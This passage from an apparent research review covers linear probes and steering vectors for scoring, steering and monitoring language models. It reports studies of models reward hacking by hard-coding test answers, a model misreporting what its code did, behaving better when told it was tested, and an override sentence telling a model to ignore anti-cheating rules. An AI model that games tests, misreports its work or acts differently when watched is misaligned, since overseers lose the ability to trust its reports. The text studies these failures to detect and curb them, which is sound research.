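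Tsatsos found that probes lost almost no performance after much heavier training. The probes, which detect harmful requests, were fitted on four base models and applied unchanged to chat models and to reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The probes used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan's most stable probes, those for refusal, also used XSTest, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest.

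The angle poorly predicted how much the probe degraded because changes perpendicular to w don't affect the score. If rotation were the only change and the two classes formed round clusters of equal spread, the fraction of class separation a probe kept would equal the cosine of the angle. That predicts 82 to 86% for the reasoning models, but Tsatsos measured 88 to 98%.

Training that reshapes a model's character may change the direction more than reinforcement learning on code does. Sturgeon and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.40 between truth directions before and after deep character training, and about 0.58 before and after emergent misalignment. Preference training also shapes how an assistant behaves, so a probe may not work after it, even if one still worked after reinforcement learning on code.

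### Changes of topic, language and source

A probe can stay accurate when the topic changes. Gilg's probe predicted Gemma's task choices almost as well on topics left out of training as on new tasks from familiar topics. But all the tasks came from the same pool. Switching to a different dataset often also changes the writing style, difficulty and labelling rules, and the supervised probes of Maiya and colleagues became much less consistent when applied across datasets.

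Tsatsos's probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out types of prompts from XSTest, but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a second collection of harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.64 on OR-Bench, so on one model, reading activations improved the AUC by just 0.03.

Cut-offs transferred even less well. Tsatsos chose one that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. So a score may still be usable for ranking outputs after its cut-off has become useless, as in the shifted context above.

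The format of the text can also affect how well a probe works. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted truth probes on plain statements and applied them to the same kind of statements in chat format. At the layers they chose, AUC stayed at 0.92 on Llama and 0.99 on Qwen, and mainly the overall level of the scores changed. In Llama's earlier layers, the probes' performance fell to chance.

Adding text to a prompt can make a probe less accurate, even when the text carries no relevant information. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that probes for the labels of a text scored 0.77 to 0.83 under a model's original prompt, but 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers changed the prompt to adapt the model. Padding of the same length also made the probes less accurate, so a longer context may cause some of the loss by itself.

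There is indirect evidence that a score can carry over to other languages. Razin and colleagues found that reward heads generalized better to translated outputs than rewards based on token probabilities. But they trained reward models for the purpose, and a frozen model may represent translations less similarly. People who speak different languages may also prefer different levels of detail or politeness. A developer should therefore test each language with preferences from its speakers, not only with translations of pairs that English speakers judged.

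### Fitting on varied contexts

Training a probe on a mix of contexts can make it rely more on the part of the representation that separates preferred from rejected outputs in the same direction across those contexts. Suppose the preferred output's representation minus the rejected one's is (2, 1) in ordinary conversations and (−2, 1) in role-play. A difference-of-means probe trained only on ordinary conversations has w = (2, 1), which scores the preferred output 5 points higher than the rejected one in ordinary conversations but 3 points lower in role-play. Training on an equal mixture gives w = (0, 1), which scores the preferred output 1 point higher in both.

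With w scaled to length 1, the mixture reduces the lead in ordinary conversations from about 2.2 points to 1, so noise will reverse more comparisons. If every useful coordinate changed sign between the contexts, no single direction could work in both.

Varied examples help only when they separate the properties that the probe might confuse. Ally and rival trials did this in Jayabahu's game, but opposite-day examples did not stop the factuality probe from failing in the chakras conversation. A preference score needs persona pairs, good answers that the model tends to avoid, and pairs from long conversations. All of these require human labels, which are hardest to get for failures that nobody has observed yet.

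### Refitting and realignment

After a model update, a developer who still has the labelled texts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) say that this takes few resources and is usually better than transferring the old probe. Duan found that refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. For preference probes, the old model may have written many of the labelled outputs, so the developer should also collect some comparisons between outputs from the new model.

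If the labels are no longer available, realignment may work. The developer runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that Duan classed as needing repair. Duan counted recovering half the lost AUC as a repair, which is lenient, but the private-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

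Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same in small models. Probe performance fell close to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a similar map restored it. A map can also transfer a probe to a different model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes transferred this way kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. But a map fitted on neutral text would not correct a score that reverses only during certain conversations.

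Refitting is also risky, because the new probe may measure something different from the old one. Jayabahu varied the instructions in the secret-bit game without changing the model. Probes refitted for each of 14 variants had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In one variant, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the fixed probe had 0.986.

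A fixed probe isn't always better than a refitted one. When Jayabahu moved probes from the game where the bit was stated to one where the model had to infer it, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Comparing fixed and refitted probes on cases where the competing properties disagree is more informative than relying on either alone.

### Known answers inside the live context

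Refitting and realignment can't show whether a score has reversed in the current conversation. A developer can check by adding a question with a known answer to a temporary copy of the conversation, which the user never sees, and scoring a good and a bad reply. If the bad reply scores higher, the system can stop relying on the probe and ask another model or a person to review the output.

The question has to concern the topic under discussion. In the chakras conversation, a generic science question would have passed the check even though the relevant scores had reversed. For a preference score, the pairs should also test the quality being scored, such as honesty about a user's mistake or refusal of a harmful request.

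Testing a score on several pairs is more reliable than testing it on one. A score that has become unrelated to quality would still rank a single pair correctly half the time, but it would get ten pairs all right only about once in 1,024 attempts if the results were independent. Results on similar questions are not fully independent, so the real chance of getting all ten right is higher.

The added question can itself change the role the model is playing, as Lampinen and colleagues say may have happened in their own tests. A result also applies only to that point in the conversation, because the next speaker or reply may change the score again. Reversing the sign after a failed check would also be risky, because the score would then be wrong about the generic facts it had still scored correctly.

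## Steering a model along its preference direction

To steer a model along its preference direction, a developer adds a multiple of w to its activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength. Each layer adds its own output to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, so the added piece travels through the later layers and can influence the next token. Its effect on the score follows from the arithmetic:

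w · h′ = w · h + α(w · w) = w · h + α‖w‖²

The score at that layer rises by α times the squared length of w, regardless of what the model then writes. In the three-coordinate example, w = (2, −1, 0.5) has a squared length of 5.25. Adding w once to the flawed output B = (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 0, 0.5). This raises the score from 1 to 6.25 and reduces the error coordinate to zero, but the text of B still contains the error.

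A higher score during steering is not evidence of a better output. To find out whether steering helped, a developer can run the finished text through the unmodified model and score it with the probe. A better test is to have people compare steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which is which, because that doesn't rely on the probe.

### Why a direction that predicts well can steer badly

Regression can give a coordinate weight only because it cancels noise. In the earlier example of this, preferred outputs were higher by 1 on the first coordinate and no different on the second, and the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.8. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference of means is still (1, 0), but the best linear classifier points along

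w = (5.26, −4.74)

The second weight is now nearly as large as the first. If the second coordinate measures formality and the first measures a mixture of helpfulness and formality, the probe has to subtract formality to measure helpfulness. Steering along w would then have the unintended effect of pushing the model towards much less formal writing.

The push also moves activations to values they seldom take, on which later layers have had little training. Because the two coordinates rise and fall together, activations vary little along (1, −1), with a standard deviation of only 0.32. A step along w is almost entirely in that direction, so a step of length 1 moves an activation about three standard deviations.

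Haufe and colleagues (2014) described this distinction for brain data in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, and contrast it with the pattern that the signal produces in them. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern's direction, which in the example is (1, 0) again. Steering along the pattern also raises the score more than any other push of the same size, when size is measured relative to the activations' own variation.

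Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on the same concepts in *AxBench*. They used 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and generated 144 training texts per concept. An AI judge gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

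| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| Direction trained for both tasks at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Sparse autoencoder features steered better than the probe, although they detected concepts much less well. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the features that detected each concept best, their detection score rose to 0.917 and their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

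Many of these concepts are narrow, such as terms related to apple trees, and inserting a concept into an answer is not the same as improving the answer. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a steering vector by its pairwise accuracy.

### Steering Gemma's choices between tasks

The best evidence that a preference direction can control choices comes from Gilg and colleagues, who fitted a probe to Gemma-3-27B's own choices and used it to steer the model. The prompt offered two tasks. At layer 23, they added the probe's vector to the activations at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other. With a vector 6% as long as an average activation, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time when it made a choice. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

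The researchers tested 150 pairs in both orders, so a bias towards one position can't explain the result. They chose the layer using 50 pairs, two of which were also in the main test, and chose the 6% limit after seeing the main results. The exact endpoints are therefore exploratory, but the effect is far too large to depend on them.

Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, pushing one down could make Gemma avoid it completely, while pushing it up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most benign tasks highly.

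Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and best at layer 23, whereas the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. An experiment on the end-of-turn token suggests why. The researchers recorded that token's activations while Gemma processed two tasks in one order, then pasted them into a run with the order reversed. Pasting them at any single layer up to 24 almost never changed Gemma's choice. Pasting them at a single layer from 28 to 34 changed it more than half the time, but at layer 35 the effect nearly vanished. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate the tasks in earlier layers, gather the result at the end-of-turn token, and use it before layer 35. After that, a probe can still detect the preference, but changing it there has little effect on the choice.

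Gemma doesn't need the preference direction to make its choices. Removing it from every token's activations left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23. The simplest explanation is that other directions carry enough of the same information. Removing the probe's direction from Maiya and colleagues' judges had similarly little effect.

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities well, but steering along its direction had little effect. The probe's correlation with utilities was 0.946, compared with 0.874 for Gemma's probe at its steering layer. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Even vectors twice as long as an average activation never changed it by more than 0.17. This pilot used only ten pairs, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through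 only some of its component networks, and this may weaken an intervention at a single layer.

### Open-ended prompts

When a model chooses between two tasks, the vector can mark one as more attractive. On open-ended prompts, which offer no such choice, the same vector can amplify whichever persona is active. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma reflective questions while it played the evil persona, and steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. Steering also seemed to make a contrarian persona more contrarian.

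The default assistant changed in other ways. Steering it down the direction made it invent safety concerns about ordinary requests. Steering it up made it arrogant, where a developer might have expected it to become more helpful. It dismissed some work as beneath it and rated its willingness to do a task at 12 on a scale that ended at 10.

The direction in these results was fitted to the model's own choices. Fitting it to human choices might avoid the problem if the training pairs separate what people approve of from what the model is inclined to do. But a vector tested in short prompts may not keep its effect in longer ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that one had the opposite effect on answers after a long conversation.

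### Averaging preferred and rejected replies

The simplest way to steer towards labelled preferences is to use the difference of means. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, built a method called PaLRS on this idea:

1. They took 100 pairs of chosen and rejected replies to mathematics or coding questions, and ran the model on each reply without its question.
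2. At a range of middle and late layers, they subtracted the average activation for rejected replies from the average for chosen ones. They did this at the template tokens that mark the end of the text.
3. They kept the difference with the largest inner product, ignoring its sign, with the average activation for chosen replies. They then rescaled it to the length of that average.
4. While the model answered new questions, they added α times this vector at every token of the selected layer.

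PaLRS steering vectors improved all five models tested. Gains were about 3 to 9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72% to 82% after rounding. On HumanEval, a programming test, gains were 2 to 10 points. The vectors also outperformed DPO fine-tuning on the same 100 pairs. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, PaLRS took 31 seconds, compared with 300 for DPO.

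A hundred pairs is very little data for DPO, so this comparison doesn't show that steering would outperform DPO with a normal training set. La Cava and Tagarelli also report the best settings from a grid search, on reduced versions of the benchmarks, which probably overstates how well PaLRS performs. The labels mostly favour correct solutions, so the results don't establish that the method would work as well for tone, tact or other qualities on which people differ.

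The steering strength α also has to be chosen carefully. Some models did best with α around 0.6 to 0.8, while others were already getting worse at 0.4 to 0.6, and all of them were clearly oversteered at α = 1. Side effects were usually small, but on the three-billion-parameter Llama, steering with the mathematics vector lowered the coding score from 60% to 56%.

### Training the vector on what it does

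Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, developed a method, RePS, that trains the vector while applying it. Each training example has an instruction and two replies, an ordinary one and one that works in the desired concept. With the vector added, the model should find the concept reply more probable. The training objective raises log σ(Δ), where

Δ = β × (log-probability per token of the concept reply) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary reply)

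This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, with log-probabilities in place of scores. The factor β is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model assigns the concept reply a low probability. A second term trains the reverse behaviour by removing any positive projection on the vector from the activations and rewarding the model for preferring the ordinary reply. The steering strength varies randomly during training.

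RePS treats the concept reply as preferred because another AI model wrote it to contain the concept, not because anyone liked it better. RePS could use human choices in the same way, but the published tests measure control over concepts.

The table compares RePS with prompting and two other kinds of training on AxBench concepts. Scores for the two smaller models are averages over two layers. The larger models were tested on a different set of concepts and wrote longer responses, so scores are comparable only within a column.

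| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Single vector, trained only to make concept replies probable | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A single trained vector beats LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, on every model except the smallest. Prompting still performs best on the three larger models. The preference objective adds little on the two largest.

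How the researchers trained the vector seems to have mattered more. In the original AxBench tests, a vector trained to make replies expressing the concept more likely averaged only 0.026. With random steering strengths and a new search for good settings, the same kind of vector averaged 0.65 on those two Gemma-2 models. BiPO, an earlier preference-based method, averaged 0.19. Wu and colleagues think that BiPO's use of reply probabilities relative to the unmodified model makes it less effective when the desired behaviour is unusual.

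Vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to override the developer, because the user's text can contradict an instruction in the prompt but can't switch off a change to the activations. In one test, the developer wanted the model to avoid certain concepts, and the user told it to ignore such rules. On Gemma-3-12B, a written rule placed before the user's message scored 0.43 out of 2, while subtracting a RePS vector scored 0.87. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.28 and 0.73. Without such attacks, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector did.

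### Predicting whether a vector will work

The same difference of means can describe one set of pairs well and another poorly. Suppose the pairs in one set have differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and the pairs in another have differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both sets average to (1, 0). Each difference in the first set has a cosine of 0.98 with the average. In the second set the cosine is 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well.

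In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality to test whether this agreement predicts success. For each set, Braun measured how far a difference-of-means vector shifted the model towards the intended answer, and how often it shifted the model the wrong way. Steering was more reliable on sets where the individual differences agreed more closely with their average.

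Steering was also more reliable when the two classes were better separated along the vector. Braun measured this separation as the distance between the class means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. In the example with correlated coordinates, the separation is 1 along the difference of means, (1, 0), and 2.3 along the classifier's direction, (5.26, −4.74). A probe could therefore have high accuracy on data for which Braun's results would predict unreliable steering. Both separations are easy to compute and give an early warning of this problem.

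La Cava and Tagarelli offer a different argument for the reliability of their vectors. They found small angles between the activations for chosen and rejected replies, and took this as evidence that the differences point the same way from pair to pair. Small angles don't show this, because if the chosen and rejected activations are (100, 1) and (100, 0) in one pair and swapped in another, both angles are tiny but the differences point in opposite directions. The cosine between the differences is a better test.

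Braun also compared vectors from seven styles of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same behaviours, so rewording the training prompts is unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly. Braun suggests that no single direction approximates such a behaviour well. These results are correlations on one older model with multiple-choice answers, so steering still has to be tested on real outputs even when the cosine similarity is promising.

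### Capping

Adding a vector changes every token, including those that need no correction. Capping intervenes only when the projection on an unwanted direction passes a threshold. For a direction v of length 1, with projection p = v · h and threshold τ, the rule is

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)v

A cap at τ = −4 lowers a projection of 3 to −4 and leaves a projection of −6 unchanged. Subtracting 7v from every token would also move 3 to −4, but it would move −6 to −13. RePS uses a cap at τ = 0 to remove positive projections.

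*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) applies capping to reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success without doing the intended task. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They built v from the difference between the model's average activations on reasoning passages where it cheated and on passages where it declined to cheat. They applied the cap at layer 35 to every reasoning token, and measured the model's ordinary ability on versions of the problems with correct tests.

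| Intervention | Cheated on corrupted tests | Solved the original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Adding −4v to every token | 2% | 70% |
| Adding a separately trained vector (strength 16) | 0% | 82% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 77% |

Capping clearly worked, as did every other method tested. Each rate comes from 60 runs, two at each of 30 problems, so a rate of 3% has a 90% interval of 1 to 10%. The results don't show whether a strict cap works better or worse than simple addition or written rules. Capping disturbs the activations less, but the results don't show that it preserves ability better.

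Meek and colleagues argue that written rules are fragile. When they added a sentence to the task telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, the rules lost most of their benefit. This fits the RePS results, but they didn't test a capped model with the same sentence.

Steering along the direction also affects behaviour other than cheating. Passages in which the model declines to cheat tend to come just before it submits its work, so steering away from cheating also steers the model towards finishing. This may account for some of the rise in honest submissions, from 60% without steering to 85% with the strictest cap. In short stories the model wrote, steering towards cheating made characters lie more often, while steering away from it had a smaller effect.

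The methods also reduced reward hacking on tasks without code, but the researchers had to choose new strengths and thresholds on 91 examples because the projections were distributed differently. The strongest vector, retrained for these tasks, cut the rate of reward hacking from 42% without steering to 6%, but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%.

A preference direction points towards what the developer wants, so it calls for a floor, which raises any projection below τ to τ, instead of a cap. Meek and colleagues tried this with a direction for reasoning that cites the written rules. The highest floor left cheating at 10%, while adding the same direction to every token reduced it to 3%. One possible reason is that a floor has to supply something that is missing most of the time, whereas a cap has to stop only occasional bad moments.

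Capping or flooring the projection on v also interferes with monitoring. A cap keeps the projection at or below τ, and a floor keeps it at or above τ, however the model behaves. A monitor that uses the same direction must therefore read the activations before the intervention, and even those readings depend on text that the model wrote under steering.

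## Ranking, monitoring and correcting outputs without training on the score

Without training the model on the score, a developer can also use it to pick the best of several finished outputs, label pairs that nobody has compared, or flag outputs for review. The model then can't learn to exploit the score's errors. But some outputs will still happen to score too high, and picking the highest-scoring output can select one of them.

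### Choosing the best of several outputs

How much best-of-N improves quality depends on the correlation ρ between the score and true quality. Suppose that, across outputs to the same prompt, the two are jointly normal. The score then ranks two random outputs correctly with probability

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The linear probe on Ouro had an accuracy of 61.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between score and quality. An output that scores k standard deviations above average therefore has an expected quality 0.35k standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the output with the highest of 16 scores raises expected quality by about 0.6 standard deviations. A score perfectly correlated with quality would raise it by 1.8.

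This estimate assumes that the 16 outputs vary in the same way as the test pairs. If one model's samples are closer in quality than those pairs, a standard deviation is a smaller difference in quality, and the score will probably rank the samples less accurately. The estimate also treats each human choice as a correct judgment of quality. If 20% of the labels are wrong, accuracy is 69%, as calculated earlier, so the correlation would be about 0.57 and best-of-16 would gain one standard deviation.

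### Why more samples can make the choice worse

Joint normality matters most, because it implies that a higher score always means higher expected quality. Picking the highest score favours both good outputs and ones the score overrates. Under joint normality, quality accounts for the same share of a high score on average, however high the score. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the top scores come mostly from errors.

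Suppose one output in 100 has a feature that the score overrates so much that the output outscores every ordinary one, and that such outputs are 3 standard deviations worse than average. The table gives the expected quality of the selected output, in standard deviations above the average ordinary output.

| Outputs sampled | Perfect score | Score with a correlation of 0.35 | Same score with the rare flaw |
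|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.83 | −0.99 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.00 | −2.69 |

In best-of-64 selection, there is a 47% chance that at least one sample has the flaw, and the score then picks a flawed sample. But the flaw appears in only about 2% of random pairs, so it lowers pairwise accuracy from 61.5% to 60.3%, a drop that is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test.

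Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that picking the highest-scoring reply can amplify an error in the scoring. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked the poem, disliked it or had no stated opinion. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the feedback became positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. When they used UltraRM, an ordinary reward model, to pick the best of up to 32 replies, this gap widened as the number of replies grew.

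### Spreading a few human labels over many pairs

A score can also supply labels for training. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted a linear probe to 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained a model on the resulting data. The probe labels a fixed set of outputs once, so training can't search for new outputs that the probe overrates.

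The probe was trained on single outputs, using activations from three layers just past the middle of each model. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, it was right 57 to 62% of the time. The same models, including one with 14 billion parameters, did no better than chance when asked for a verdict. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right 89.9% of the time, so the probe's advantage depends on the data.

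Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF, which by the earlier calculation allows a ceiling anywhere from 63 to 75%. The rate therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe is close to the ceiling.

To test the labels, the researchers compared models trained with DPO on 50,000 probe labels with models trained directly on the 500 human labels. An AI judge preferred the model trained on probe labels more often at four of five model sizes. The margin was largest on Qwen 3 14B, where that model won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. With more human labels, direct training overtook the probe method at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for most models, and before 1,000 for Gemma 3 4B. The probe method therefore saves at most a couple of thousand labels, which matters mainly for groups whose preferences are expensive to collect.

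The results depend on the training method. With DPO, models trained on probe labels beat models trained on random labels in 13 of 15 comparisons. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a variant of DPO meant to overfit less, because its results with probe labels came closest to those with the original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, the IPO models trained on probe labels lost to models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. So IPO's apparent tolerance of noisy labels isn't good evidence that the probe labels helped.

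The 50,000 labels also contain no more information about people's preferences than the original 500. The probe's errors are consistent, so labelling more pairs doesn't average them out. If the 500 pairs led the probe to favour long answers, a model trained on the large dataset will learn to write them.

On the multinational PRISM dataset, preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations in a pretrained model, but the difference shrank or disappeared after preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that training a model on mainstream preferences makes it poor at predicting other people's. Their evidence is mostly visual, but a developer choosing which model should supply the activations could easily try a pretrained one too.

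### Marking how much better an output is

A comparison shows which output is better but not by how much. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LEGEND*, used a direction in a model's activations to estimate the missing amount for safety:

1. They took harmful requests and had a model without safety training answer them. They paired each answer with a stock refusal.
2. They averaged the difference between the last-token activations for the refusal and for the harmful answer, and scaled the result to length 1.
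3. For each pair in a preference dataset, they projected the difference between the safer and the less safe response onto this direction.
4. They sorted the projections into ten equal groups and gave each group a margin m, from 0.1 for the smallest projections to 1 for the largest.

They then trained ordinary reward models with the loss

−log σ(r(safer) − r(less safe) − m)

Suppose the reward model scores the safer response one point higher. With a margin of 0.1, the gradient pushing the scores apart is 0.29, which is the probability of the wrong choice after subtracting the margin from the lead. With a margin of 1, the gradient is 0.50, so the reward model learns to separate clearly different responses by more. If the projection contradicts the human label, the pair goes in the lowest group, so training still uses the label but requires only a small lead.

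LEGEND's margins raised accuracy by about 2 points on each of two safety datasets, averaged over four reward models. Averaging the margins from three separately trained reward models gave similar gains but took up to 276 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for LEGEND. Without the grouping step, accuracy was at least 1.4 points lower, which suggests that the exact projections are noisy.

Feng and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 to 256 outputs. With 128 or 256 samples, the models trained with margins won some comparisons judged by GPT-4 by 7 to 14 points. The test had only 100 questions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. With fewer samples, these models sometimes lost because they picked harmless replies that had nothing to do with the question. This is not very surprising, since the safety direction came from stock refusals and contained no information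 about relevance.

### Watching for a single fault

Monitoring requires a decision about each output on its own. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers computed a direction as the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. To learn what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for passages with high projections on it. One such passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast.

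Goodfire studied three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents, and counted between 50 and 96% of runs as reward hacking. Its examples include copying a memorised solution, which is plainly cheating, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which aren't necessarily cheating. According to Goodfire, the probes catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning, and they generalise well beyond the examples used to fit them. They also cost much less to run than a judge that reads every transcript.

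A probe is worth having only if the fault is hard to detect in the output. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that probes detected hacks almost perfectly during reinforcement learning, but that simple checks of the output did just as well. The subtle hacks that would have justified a probe almost never appeared.

Subtler cases exist in other settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The transcripts looked so honest that peralice at first thought the automatic grader was raising false alarms, but the model had misstated which numbers its code used. A monitor that trusts the model's account would miss this, but checking the code would catch it.

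A detector for one fault can separate outputs that a preference score cannot. In the three-coordinate example, the weights (0, 1, 0) give the flawed outputs B and C a 1 and the sound output A a 0, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates B and C from A. The preference score gives both A and C a 3, so no cut-off on it can separate those two.

A detector also learns from different labels than a preference score does. It is trained on outputs known to have the fault or not, which gives its cut-off a meaning, whereas the comparisons used to train a preference score leave its zero point undetermined. But the detector ignores every other fault and can't choose between two acceptable outputs. A developer who wants to block one kind of failure should fit a probe to that failure and use the preference score to rank the remaining outputs.

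### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The table shows its results on 100,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

Every row uses the same detector. Nearly all its alarms would be real at the rates of hacking that Goodfire measured. But if a fault affected one output in 1,000, a reviewer would read about 11 sound outputs for each faulty one among those flagged. In that case, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

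Catching 90% of faults while flagging only 1% of sound outputs requires an AUC of about 0.995, if scores for faulty and sound outputs are normally distributed with equal spread. Few probes come close to this. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests had AUCs of at most 0.93 on held-out types of prompts. Under the same assumption, a probe with an AUC of 0.93 would catch only about 40% of faults while flagging 1% of sound outputs.

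Language model judges have the same problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but only 40% of their alarms were real (3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches).

Combining the probe with a judge can work better than using either alone. In the last row of the table, the probe flags 1,089 outputs, so a judge would have to read about 1% of the total. If the judge also catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, 81 real faults and about 10 false alarms remain. But an unusual, harmless output may well mislead both, which would leave more false alarms. The judge can't catch faults that the probe missed.

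A developer has to estimate how common the fault is in actual use, because a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. On peralice's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. On one task, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires a large sample of ordinary outputs. If the true rate is 0.1%, 10,000 outputs without the fault would produce only about ten false alarms, too few for a precise estimate.

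### Removing a direction from the score

If a preference score rewards something it shouldn't, a developer can edit w without collecting new comparisons. Let v be a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted property. Subtracting the projection of w on v gives

w′ = w − (w · v)v

The new score doesn't change when a representation moves along v. In the opening example, w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the length direction is v = (0, 0, 1), so w′ = (2, −1, 0). The sound output A now scores 2 and the flawed output B scores 1, so A's lead shrinks from 2 to 1. The long, flawed output C, which used to tie with A, falls to 1.

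The edit depends on v being accurate. Suppose that longer answers in the examples used to find v were also more useful, so that v comes out as (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then w · v = 1.6, and the edited weights are (1.04, −1, −0.78), which penalise length and roughly halve the weight on usefulness. A scores −0.52 and B scores 0.04, so an edit meant to remove a bias ranks B, the flawed output, first.

In an earlier method, Papadatos and Freedman fitted a linear probe to UltraRM's activations to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward as a penalty. They chose the multiple so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. When they used this adjusted reward to select replies, sycophancy fell as the number of candidates grew, whereas the ordinary reward had increased it. If both scores come from the same representation,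 subtracting the penalty also amounts to editing w, but the strength of the edit is a free choice, whereas a projection removes exactly the part of w that lies along v.

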